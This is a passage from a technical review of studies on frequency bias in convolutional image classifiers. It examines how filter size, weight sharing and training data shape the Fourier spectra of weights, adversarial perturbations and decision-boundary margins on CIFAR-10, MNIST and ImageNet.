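The attacks on CIFAR-10 networks measured robustness, but gave only indirect evidence about the frequency bias that should produce it. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied this bias directly in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks that differed mainly in layer type and compared the Fourier spectra of their weights, their input gradients and the perturbations that fooled them. The comparison tests the sparsity prediction and includes the small filters used in practical networks, which the theorem does not cover.

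### Four types of layer

The networks had one or three hidden layers of one of these types, followed by a final linear layer:

- fully connected layers with 3,072 units, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image
- convolution layers with 32 full-width filters, as in the theorem
- convolution layers with 32 bounded-width filters, which cover only a small patch of the image at a time
- locally connected layers, which look at the same small patches but have separate weights for each position in the image.

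Each network had a linear version and a version with ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. Ortega Caro and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trained each network for at least 40 passes through the data and kept the weights with the highest validation accuracy.

For the linear networks, the researchers multiplied the layers together to get the weight vector w for each class, and for the nonlinear ones they used the input gradient at each image instead. They then attacked every test image, mainly with PGD at a spatial ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, and took the Fourier transform of the resulting perturbations.

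Caro, Ju and colleagues revised the paper several times and published a journal version in 2024, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. The versions agree on the main claims but differ on MNIST.

### Linear weights are sparsest with full-width filters

The first two columns of numbers below give the norms that Ortega Caro and colleagues report for the linear networks on CIFAR-10. They seem to have left the factor 1/√d out of the Fourier transform, because their perturbations have Fourier ℓ2 norms of 17 to 26, while the PGD budgets limit the perturbations themselves to an ℓ2 norm of 2 or less. Omitting the factor would not affect comparisons between networks or the last column.

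| Linear network | Hidden layers | Fourier ℓ1 norm of w | Fourier ℓ2 norm of w | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius divided by ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 2232 | 547 | 0.24 |
| Full-width | 1 | 1598 | 545 | 0.34 |
| Bounded-width | 1 | 2623 | 501 | 0.19 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 2168 | 554 | 0.26 |
| Full-width | 3 | 1418 | 523 | 0.37 |
| Bounded-width | 3 | 2392 | 499 | 0.21 |

Full-width filters gave the smallest Fourier ℓ1 norm, consistent with the sparsity prediction. Bounded-width filters gave the largest, about 18 per cent above that of the fully connected network with one hidden layer. Ortega Caro and colleagues write in the table's caption that convolutional models have the smaller norm, which the bounded-width result contradicts. They are more accurate in the main text, where they describe the bounded-width weights as no sparser than the full-width ones.

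The last column converts the norms into robustness. Each radius is the same margin divided by a different dual norm, so the ratio of the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius to the ℓ2 radius is the Fourier ℓ2 norm of w divided by its Fourier ℓ1 norm. With one hidden layer and equal ℓ2 radii, the full-width network would withstand Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations about 1.4 times as large as the fully connected network could, and 1.8 times as large as the bounded-width one could. These figures are only estimates, because with ten classes robustness depends on the differences between the classes' weight vectors, and the paper does not report the norms of those differences.

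If practical networks behaved like these linear ones, small filters alone would make the maximality prediction fail, because a fully connected network with the same ℓ2 radius would be more robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks than a convolutional network with bounded-width filters. The WideResNet that did badly under the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack also has small filters, but Ortega Caro and colleagues did not run that attack on any of their networks, so the connection is an inference.

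Ortega Caro and colleagues say the full-width result experimentally confirms the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, but the theorem applies only to linearly separable training data. The linear networks here classified only about 40 per cent of test images correctly. With 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values per image, they almost certainly could not fit the training set either.

On data that no linear classifier can separate, the cross-entropy loss has its minimum at finite weights. All three types of network can represent every linear classifier, even the bounded-width one, because its filters can copy the image and its final layer can then apply the classifier. The best classifier is therefore essentially the same for all three, and long enough training should remove the differences in the table. These differences presumably arise because the networks learn frequencies at different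 speeds and training stopped before they had all converged.

This still fits the theorem's mechanism, because full-width weights that are still growing are concentrated on the fastest-growing frequencies. But the experiment is evidence for a bias during training, not for the limit the theorem describes.

The effect of depth is less clear. The theorem's exponent falls from 1 to 1/2 between one and three hidden layers, which should favour sparser weights. The Fourier ℓ1 norm of the full-width network fell by 11 per cent, from 1598 ± 181 to 1418 ± 214, but this difference is smaller than the reported spread. The bounded-width norm fell by 9 per cent and the fully connected norm by 3 per cent.

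### Perturbations of nonlinear networks show the same order

For the nonlinear networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues give norms only for the perturbations and show the input gradients in plots. The table lists the Fourier ℓ1 norms of the perturbations, and its linear column covers networks with one hidden layer.

| Network | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 506 | 534 |
| Locally connected | – | 588 |
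| Full-width | 376 | 405 |
| Bounded-width | 556 | 665 |
| ResNet18 | – | 627 |
| VGG19 | – | 651 |
| Shallow ResNet | – | 709 |

ResNet18 and VGG19 are standard image classifiers with 18 and 19 layers and mostly 3 by 3 filters. Every network with small convolution filters had a larger norm than the fully connected network. The bounded-width network's norm was 665, 24 per cent above the fully connected network's 534, although the caption again describes it as smaller.

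The full-width network had the smallest norm with and without ReLU, about a quarter below that of the fully connected network in each case. The plotted input gradients of the nonlinear networks were also sparser in frequency with full-width filters than with fully connected layers. This is the best sign in these measurements that the frequency bias persists in nonlinear networks, at least in small ones with full-width filters.

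The perturbations also differed in length, which affects the ℓ1 norm. Dividing the ℓ1 norm by the ℓ2 norm corrects for this. The ratio is 24 for the nonlinear fully connected network, 20 for the full-width one, 27 for the bounded-width one and 28 for ResNet18. If each norm covers a single colour channel, random noise would give about 28. By this measure, the perturbations that fool ResNet18 are spread over the frequencies about as evenly as noise.

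Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison. The caption describes the nonlinear networks' performance as similar, but in the 2021 version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52 per cent for the fully connected and full-width networks with ReLU, 63 per cent for the bounded-width network and 92 per cent for ResNet18.

More accurate networks may rely on more frequencies simply because they have learned more. Ortega Caro and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a single ResNet18, whose perturbations moved from low to high frequencies as its accuracy rose during training. This objection applies less to the linear networks, because most of their accuracies were within a few points of each other.

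### A sign attack does not reveal the weights

Ortega Caro and colleagues treat the perturbations as evidence of what a network has learned. In the 2021 version, they write that theory predicts perturbations proportional to w for linear models. This is true of the strongest ℓ2 attack, but their main attack has a spatial ℓ∞ budget. Against a two-class linear classifier, the strongest such perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, and its spectrum can be quite different from that of w.

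In the four-pixel example, the convolutional network gives a classifier with flat weights (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which use only frequency 0. The fully connected network gives one with proportional weights (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which use all four frequencies. All of these weights are positive, so the attack produces the same perturbation for both classifiers, darkening all four pixels equally.

Taking signs can also create frequencies that the weights do not contain. Suppose the weights in a row of 32 pixels follow one cycle of a cosine wave, shifted so that no weight is zero. Their signs form a square wave, which has 81 per cent of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher ones. The ratio of the Fourier ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm rises from 1.4 to 2.7. Some of the high-frequency energy in the measured perturbations could therefore come from the attack itself.

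The two kinds of spectrum were only modestly correlated. Ortega Caro and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35 for linear networks and between 0.28 and 0.50 for nonlinear ones. They suggest this is because an attack needs only a minimal perturbation and may use only some of the features a network has learned. Taking signs also weakens the correlation. For random weights with no structure, this alone would lower the rank correlation from 1 to about 0.57. Having ten classes lowers it further, because the useful direction depends on which two classes are involved.

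These problems weaken the perturbation results but do not overturn them. The three architectures rank in the same order when compared by the weights of the linear networks, which do not depend on the attack. Ortega Caro and colleagues also report that the pattern held for other attacks, including ones with an ℓ2 budget, for which the perturbation should be proportional to w. The largest gap in the evidence is for the nonlinear networks, where a table of gradient norms would have been more informative than one of perturbation norms.

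### Why small filters cannot select a few frequencies

Bounded-width networks had clearly more energy at high frequencies than the other types, in both their weights and their perturbations, although the theorem implies no bias toward high or low frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the difference with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a signal confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow frequency band.

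In a row of 32 pixels, for example, a filter with a single nonzero weight has the same magnitude at every frequency, as does a one-pixel perturbation. The spectrum of a filter with K neighbouring weights is a polynomial of degree K − 1 evaluated at 32 points on the unit circle, so it is zero at no more than K − 1 frequencies. A filter three pixels wide therefore responds to at least 30 of the 32 frequencies, whereas a full-width filter can respond to just one.

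The unwanted responses also cannot all be small. Even the three-pixel filter that best isolates low frequencies has 28 per cent of its energy above a quarter of the maximum frequency.

Ortega Caro and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem that smaller filters increase the share of high-frequency energy in the weights of a linear convolutional network, but their proof has several gaps.

- It multiplies the spectra of the convolution filters but omits the final linear layer. That layer is as wide as the image and can cancel whatever the filters do, so the result does not constrain the complete classifier.
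- It relies on a lower bound for the energy outside the chosen band. A smaller filter raises this bound, but the energy need not rise if it was already above the bound.
- It assumes that stacking layers multiplies their shares of low-frequency energy, which would make deeper networks favour high frequencies. But two filters that each have magnitude 2 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one combine to give magnitudes of 4 and 1, which raises the low-frequency share of the energy from 80 to 94 per cent.

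The uncertainty principle also limits small filters equally at low and high frequencies, because reversing the sign of every second weight swaps the two without changing the filter's width. The principle therefore explains why small filters spread energy across frequencies, but not why the energy moves towards higher ones. On photographs, the direction could come from the data, because energy that full-width weights concentrate at strong low frequencies can only spread upwards.

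Even this cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for bounded-width weights being less sparse than fully connected ones. In the extreme case, a single one-pixel-wide filter on a greyscale image only multiplies the image by a number, so the network has the same ℓ2 bias as a fully connected one. If filter width simply controlled how well a network can select frequencies, small filters should fall between the fully connected and full-width cases, but they fell outside that range.

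### The effect of filter size

The measurements are more convincing than the proof. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear convolutional networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, so that each layer needed only one channel, as in the theory. They used square filters of six widths, from 3 pixels to the full image width of 32, and trained five networks per setting. They then measured the share of the weights' energy above a fixed cut-off frequency, which the journal version describes as an arbitrary choice. The share was larger for smaller filters, and the difference was greater with three hidden layers than with one.

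Liang, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) studied larger nonlinear networks in *Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs*. They changed only the filter size in the first layer of a ResNet-34, from 3 by 3 up to 11 by 11. The networks classified photographs of faces as male or female, with results averaged over three networks per size. Larger filters moved the spectra of the perturbations to lower frequencies but hardly changed accuracy on unmodified images. Changing the filter size in every layer had a similar effect.

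This comparison avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one. The networks were about equally accurate, and the main attack searched for perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm, which follow the gradient more closely than those from a sign attack. However, the comparison measured where the perturbations' energy lies, not how many frequencies they use.

The sharp edge of a small filter may matter as well as its size. Tomen and van Gemert (2021), in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*, point out that a small filter is like a larger one with its outer weights cut off, and that this cut produces ripples across the spectrum. Engineers call this spectral leakage and reduce it by tapering the weights towards the edge.

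Tomen and van Gemert tested this on synthetic images, each the sum of three sine waves. They trained a network with one convolution layer to predict the strength of every frequency. With ordinary 7 by 7 filters, the network also predicted frequencies that were not in the image, although training directly penalized these errors. Using 11 by 11 filters whose weights fade toward the edges reduced the errors, partly because the filters were larger.

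One study compared 7 by 7 filters with and without fading on CIFAR-10, so filter size was not a factor. Fading improved accuracy, especially in deeper networks, and networks with fading filters also withstood some attacks better. The study did not measure Fourier ℓ1 norms, but its method can change a network's frequency selectivity without changing the size of its filters.

Larger filters can also improve robustness in much bigger networks. *RepLKNet* is a convolutional network with filters of up to 31 by 31 pixels. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), replacing its large filters with 3 by 3 ones, with the same training schedule and data augmentation, made it clearly less robust on several measures. RepLKNet resisted noise in every frequency band, while a ResNet was very sensitive to high-frequency noise. These results fit the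 idea that small filters contribute to poor robustness, but none of the tests limits each Fourier coefficient separately.

A lower-frequency spectrum does not by itself make a network robust. Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. These networks divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other with almost no convolution. The perturbations for the transformers had lower frequencies than those for a ResNet18 whose training was stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80 per cent. The spatial ℓ∞ attack still succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for every transformer, and on 100 per cent for the full-width, bounded-width and fully connected networks. The attack budget was so large that these success rates cannot show which network is more robust.

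### Shared weights and the role of the data

Ordinary convolution layers have small filters and apply the same filter everywhere, while locally connected layers have small filters but don't share them across positions. Ortega Caro and colleagues found less high-frequency energy in locally connected networks than in bounded-width convolutional ones, particularly with three hidden layers, so small filters alone are not enough to produce the high-frequency bias. Removing weight sharing from the first layer of the vision transformers also moved their perturbations to lower frequencies.

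Weight sharing could have this effect because every position and frequency contributes to the gradient of the same few weights in a small shared filter. If many high frequencies each help slightly with classification, together they can make the filter amplify high frequencies, which then speeds up learning at all of them. A full-width filter can adjust each frequency separately, so it does not combine their contributions in this way, and a locally connected layer does not combine contributions across positions. Ortega Caro and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would account for bounded-width weights being less sparse than fully connected ones.

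The bias also depends on the images. In the 2021 version, Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but no difference between the perturbation spectra of linear networks trained on MNIST. They attributed the MNIST result to the digits having little useful information at high frequencies.

The 2023 version instead reports a "smaller but significant" bias towards high frequencies on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The two findings may be compatible, because the earlier one rests on a visual comparison of linear networks, while the later one averages the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, over linear and nonlinear networks. The difference on MNIST could therefore come entirely from the nonlinear networks. The journal version describes the bias as independent of the dataset but also says that MNIST and FashionMNIST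 behave differently.

The absence of a difference on MNIST is not clearly a failure of the sparsity prediction, because the result concerns perturbations from a sign attack and the authors do not report the Fourier ℓ1 norms of the MNIST weights. These norms would be more useful than the ones for CIFAR-10, since linear networks come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions on MNIST, with test accuracies of 91 to 92 per cent.

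### Planted signals

Another experiment avoids the problems of reading spectra by testing what networks can learn. Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern of changes to a randomly chosen 10 or 20 per cent of the Fourier coefficients, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network can then classify the images from the pattern alone. If training favours weights with few frequencies, the network should learn these patterns easily.

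The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Network | No pattern | Pattern on 20% of coefficients | Pattern on 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Fully connected, nonlinear | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-width, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Full-width, nonlinear | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Bounded-width, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
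| Bounded-width, nonlinear | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

The nonlinear fully connected network gained 6 points with the sparser pattern, while the full-width network gained 35 and the bounded-width network 41. ReLU barely changed this ranking. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that linear and nonlinear convolutional networks share a bias towards sparsity in frequency.

The full-width results support this conclusion better than the paper's discussion suggests. Cutting the coefficients from 20 to 10 per cent halves the pattern's energy, which should make the pattern harder to find. Accuracy fell for the fully connected and bounded-width networks but rose by 8 to 9 points for the full-width networks, with and without ReLU. A preference for few frequencies could produce this result. Sparser patterns might also help because different classes then share fewer frequencies.

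The bounded-width results are harder to explain this way. These networks found the patterns most easily, although their linear versions had the least sparse weights on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Their success may have more to do with the patterns' high frequencies, where photographs have little energy to mask them. A useful control would be a pattern with the same total energy that is sparse in pixels or in another set of coordinates. Ortega Caro and colleagues mention other coordinates as a direction for future work.

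They also planted patterns in narrow bands of frequencies and tested the linear networks on them. The low band ran from 0.1 to 0.2 of the maximum frequency, the medium band from 0.4 to 0.5 and the high band from 0.8 to 0.9. They made the patterns weaker at higher frequencies, with a scale of 0.5 in the low band and 0.0005 in the high band, to match the strength of the photographs at those frequencies. All networks reached almost 100 per cent accuracy with the low-frequency pattern. The table shows their accuracy with the other two.

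| Linear network | Medium, 1 hidden layer | Medium, 3 hidden layers | High, 1 hidden layer | High, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.5 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| Full-width | 41.0 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 44.4 | 47.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 |
| Bounded-width | 50.0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 98.5 |

Caro and colleagues report that the convolutional and locally connected networks had accuracies between 39.8 and 42.5 per cent without a pattern. The full-width networks therefore gained almost nothing from medium- or high-frequency patterns, while the bounded-width network with three hidden layers gained more than 50 percentage points from each.

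A full-width network can miss a sparse signal even though it prefers to use few frequencies. It learns a weak high-frequency pattern more slowly than the stronger low frequencies, so the pattern's contribution may still be negligible when training stops. The bounded-width network can combine evidence from a whole band of frequencies, which would explain why it does so much better.

Ortega Caro and colleagues write that the band experiment confirms the bias in nonlinear ReLU networks, but they describe the networks in its results table as linear. For nonlinear networks, the only evidence from planted signals comes from the patterns spread over all frequencies.

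## Distance to the decision boundary in each frequency band on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The sparsity prediction does not specify which frequencies a network will use. In the linear theory, the training data determine this, so swapping the low and high frequencies in the training images should also swap them in the weights.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) ran nearly this experiment on nonlinear networks in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured the distance from test images to the decision boundary in each frequency band, then altered the frequencies in the training images and measured again.

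### Bands of the discrete cosine transform

The bands come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform best known from JPEG compression. For a row of N pixels, the coefficient at index k is

D(x)[k] = λₖ · Σₙ x[n] · cos((2n + 1)kπ/2N), with n running from 0 to N − 1,

where λₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) for all other k. With these factors the DCT preserves length, as F does. The wave at index k completes k/2 cycles across the row. All the coefficients are real, so there are no phases to handle, but each wave has a fixed position. A shifted wave of the same frequency spreads over several DCT coefficients, and a DCT band therefore matches a Fourier band only approximately.

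An image has one coefficient for each pair of vertical and horizontal frequency indices. These coefficients form a square that runs from uniform brightness at the top left to the finest checkerboard at the bottom right. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slid an 8 by 8 window down the diagonal of this square, one index at a time on MNIST and two at a time on CIFAR-10. This gives 21 overlapping bands on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The lowest band covers indices 0 to 7 in both directions, and the highest covers the last eight.

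The diagonal leaves out patterns that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, such as fine stripes. A separate grid of blocks that included them showed similar trends. All the bands have the same number of coefficients, so the attacker has equally many degrees of freedom in each. The band-limited Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 may have used bands of unequal size.

### Searching inside one band

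The margin of an image in a band B is the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label and uses only the coefficients in B. For a two-class linear classifier it has a closed form,

margin_B = y⟨w, x⟩ / √(Σ D(w)[k]²), with k running over the coefficients in B.

A small margin in a band means that much of the weight vector's energy lies in that band. If one band's margin is ten times another's, the first band has a hundredth as much of the energy.

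For nonlinear networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that repeats the linear calculation. At each step, it replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, finds the nearest boundary between the current class and another one, and moves the image just far enough to reach it. It stops when the label changes. The attack confines the search to a frequency band by discarding gradient components outside that band.

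*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) explains why the experiment uses DeepFool instead of PGD. PGD searches for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed size limit, whereas the experiment needs the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. More elaborate attacks generally found very similar perturbations but took longer. DeepFool can still miss a shorter perturbation, so the measured margins are upper bounds. The experimenters also let pixel values leave the valid range because they were measuring distances and didn't need usable images.

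The method was checked on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which determined the label. A fully connected network trained on 10,000 such points had a median margin of 2.5 in that direction, 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it, and 27.9 in an unrestricted random three-dimensional subspace. The last margin was smaller than 102 because an unrestricted subspace nearly always overlaps a little with the useful direction. Measuring in random subspaces therefore obscures differences between directions. Margins in random subspaces were also all of similar size on images, so any pattern across DCT bands reflects a real link between frequency and what the network uses.

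### Margins before any change to the data

The researchers trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, to 99.35 per cent test accuracy on MNIST. Its margins were small in the low-frequency bands and large in the high-frequency ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. It reached 93.03 per cent accuracy, and its margins were nearly the same in every band. They plot the median margins for all these networks without printing the values, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Other architectures gave similar curves on each dataset, and margins on training images hardly differed from those on test images.

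In the linear approximation, equal margins in bands of equal size mean that the input gradient has about the same energy in each band. The CIFAR-10 network's sensitivity was therefore spread across the spectrum, although the network may have used only a few coefficients within each band. The MNIST network concentrated on one part of the spectrum, which may help explain why the perturbation spectra of linear models on MNIST were similar regardless of layer type.

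### Margins after the data change

The curves alone don't show how much of the effect comes from the images and how much from the architecture, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the DCT coefficients along both axes. This swaps the low-frequency and high-frequency content. The resulting images look like noise but keep all the original information.

Networks trained on the reversed MNIST and ImageNet images had small margins at high frequencies and large ones at low frequencies, though the curves were not exact mirror images of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the original curve was nearly flat, so reversing it made little visible difference.

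The architecture still had some influence. LeNet was 99.34 per cent accurate on both ordinary and reversed MNIST images, but DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from 93.03 to 88.51 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50's from 76.15 to 68.12 per cent on ImageNet. The researchers did not tune the training for the reversed images, which may explain part of the drop. The rest presumably comes from small filters and pooling, which suit images whose neighbouring pixels are similar.

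Two filtering experiments removed frequencies instead of moving them. For low-pass CIFAR-10, the researchers kept only the 16 by 16 block of lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, a quarter of the total. For high-pass MNIST, they deleted the 14 by 14 block of lowest-frequency coefficients, leaving 588 of 784. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Training images | Original test images | Filtered test images |
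|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.03 | 27.45 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Low-pass | 89.67 | 88.51 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | Original | 99.53 | 15.73 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | High-pass | 88.38 | 98.71 |

The DenseNet-121 trained on low-pass images had large margins at high frequencies. In the highest band, 95 per cent of test images needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above 5.05 to reach the decision boundary. This norm is about ten times the usual budget of 0.5 and corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 23 grey levels. By contrast, the margins of the ResNet-18 trained on high-pass MNIST grew at low frequencies, and the network relied on high frequencies that networks trained on ordinary digits mostly do not use.

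Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks become insensitive to directions that do not help separate the classes. The MNIST result suggests that networks can also be largely insensitive to directions that would help. The frequencies left after high-pass filtering are enough for 98.71 per cent accuracy, yet a network trained on images that also contain the low frequencies makes little use of the high ones. The linear convolutional network in the four-pixel example likewise used only frequency 0, although the other three frequencies would also have separated the classes.

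The researchers also trained a DenseNet-121 in three stages, first on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images, then for 30 epochs on the low-pass images alone, and finally for 30 epochs on the mixture again. Accuracy on high-pass images fell from 57.29 to 10.01 per cent, which is chance level, in the second stage and recovered to 59.11 per cent in the third. Accuracy on low-pass images stayed between 86 and 88 per cent. The high-frequency margins on low-pass images rose in the second stage and fell again in the third.

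This loss of sensitivity does not follow from the linear analysis. In a linear convolutional network with full-width filters, the weights for a frequency missing from the data receive no gradient, so they do not change and lose influence only as the other weights grow. The DenseNet-121 has small filters that each respond to many frequencies, so learning from low frequencies can also change its response to high ones. Weight decay, which the researchers used in their standard training, may have contributed by shrinking weights that the training data no longer kept large. The experiment does not separate these possible causes.

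### An ℓ2 margin is not a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius

The interventions support one part of the linear picture, that the data largely determine which frequencies matter. They provide much less evidence about sparsity, because the margin in a band depends only on the total energy there. For example, if two linear classifiers have the same energy in a band of 64 coefficients, their ℓ2 margins in that band are equal even if one has all the energy in a single coefficient and the other spreads it evenly. If the attack instead limits each coefficient separately, the classifier with one coefficient withstands a budget eight times as large, because spreading the energy evenly makes the sum of magnitudes √64 = 8 times greater.

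The maximality prediction concerns this kind of budget, but with Fourier rather than DCT coefficients. A network could have large ℓ2 margins in most bands and still have a small Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, because an attacker with a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget can use every band at once. For a linear classifier and non-overlapping bands, the values of 1/margin² for each band add up to the value for the whole spectrum. For Fourier-ℓ∞ radii, the values of 1/radius add up instead. Combining many bands that each have a weak effect therefore helps a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker more than an ℓ2 attacker.

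### How adversarial training shifts the sensitivity

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the measurements on networks trained against attacks with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Margins rose most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were about a hundred times those of the standard network. On CIFAR-10, the margin curve had been nearly flat but now rose towards high frequencies, and training on frequency-reversed images clearly reversed it.

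The perturbations used in this training had hardly any high-frequency energy on CIFAR-10, so small low-frequency changes to the images made the network insensitive to high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a general sensitivity of training to the exact position of the training points, which they reproduced on artificial data. They also tested this sensitivity on CIFAR-10 by adding adversarial perturbations to 100 training images and fine-tuning a trained ResNet-18 on the resulting data. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations, but changed far less around other training images. This test did not separate the frequency bands, so it does not show that this sensitivity causes the large gains at high frequencies.

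The heat maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* show a similar shift using a different method. Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 norm and random sign to CIFAR-10 images, without searching for the most harmful phase, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. With a norm of 4 per colour channel, the wave has an amplitude of about 45 grey levels, and its Fourier coefficients are about 90 times the maximum allowed by a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

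The standard WideResNet-28-10 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues instead added random noise with at most one cycle across the image in each direction, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either the adversarially trained network or the one trained with Gaussian noise.

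This loss at the lowest frequencies is compatible with the larger margins after adversarial training. The noise had a random direction and changed pixels by a root mean square of 64 grey levels, far beyond any perturbation budget used in training. A margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the worst direction. Adversarial training can increase that distance while making the network rely more on coarse patterns, which large random changes disrupt. The lowest DCT band also extends to 3.5 cycles in each direction, so it averages over a wider range of frequencies.

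Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog. Its accuracy on the most severe fog was only 46.26 per cent, compared with 74.29 per cent for the standard network. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, read this as a claim that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no robustness to those frequencies, and they report the opposite for adversarial perturbations. The two results are compatible, because the network trained on fog noise did become more robust to low-frequency waves. It was less accurate on fog, which has the same average spectrum as the noise but a different structure.

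### Are high frequencies the weak direction?

Studies seem to disagree about which frequencies make networks vulnerable, mostly because they use different datasets, define "high" frequency differently and measure different quantities. Some researchers hold that standard networks are fragile because they rely on faint high-frequency patterns, while others have built successful attacks from low frequencies alone. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls these findings contradictory.

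The frequencies at which a network is most vulnerable depend mainly on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues confined attacks to one of 64 DCT frequencies at a time. Against standard networks, high-frequency attacks worked better on CIFAR-10, but low-frequency ones worked better on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. Adversarial training reversed the trend on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged on the other two. The gradient spectra of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 showed the same differences between datasets, and shrinking the larger images did not remove them. Much of the evidence that networks are fragile at high frequencies comes from CIFAR-10.

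The results still differ slightly on CIFAR-10 itself, where Maiya and colleagues found high frequencies weaker and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found all bands about equally weak. Maiya and colleagues used attacks with a spatial ℓ∞ budget and took the sign of each pixel's change after selecting the frequency, which they acknowledge leaks some low-frequency energy into high frequencies. The networks also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

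"High frequency" can also refer to different parts of the spectrum. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found a standard ResNet-50 sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, but their main heat map covers only waves of up to 31 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide, where the maximum is 112. These are roughly the lowest four of the 14 bands that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used on ImageNet, so the finding need not conflict with the network's large margins at high frequencies. In a heat map of the whole spectrum, made with stronger waves, the largest errors fill a wide area around the lowest frequencies. By both error and margin, the network is therefore weakest towards the lower end of the spectrum, except perhaps at the very lowest frequencies.

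Other studies examine the spectrum of a finished perturbation rather than the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues describe the PGD perturbations of a standard network as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are, and also as uniformly distributed across frequencies. Both can be true because photographs have so little high-frequency energy that even a flat spectrum has relatively more of it. For a linear classifier, nearly equal margins across frequencies imply a flat spectrum, because the shortest harmful perturbation has the most energy where the margin is smallest. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations for a standard ImageNet network rely less on high frequencies than those for a CIFAR-10 network.

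Removing frequencies from a finished perturbation is a weaker test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width. For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent, then fell to zero as the filter let through the middle and high frequencies. This shows which frequencies made these attacks succeed, but not that the networks resist low-frequency attacks. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a perturbation among the frequencies that pass through it, which is why Yin and colleagues did not expect JPEG compression to work as a defence.

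Chen and colleagues also provide evidence that architecture influences which frequency bands are weak. Attacks on vision transformers worked mainly through low and middle frequencies on the same datasets, while attacks on convolutional networks relied on middle and high frequencies even on TinyImageNet. This agrees with the effects of filter size and weight sharing that Ortega Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. For a given architecture, moving or deleting frequencies in the training images still changed which bands were weak, and on MNIST it nearly reversed their order.

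## Fourier sparsity of nonlinear networks near individual images

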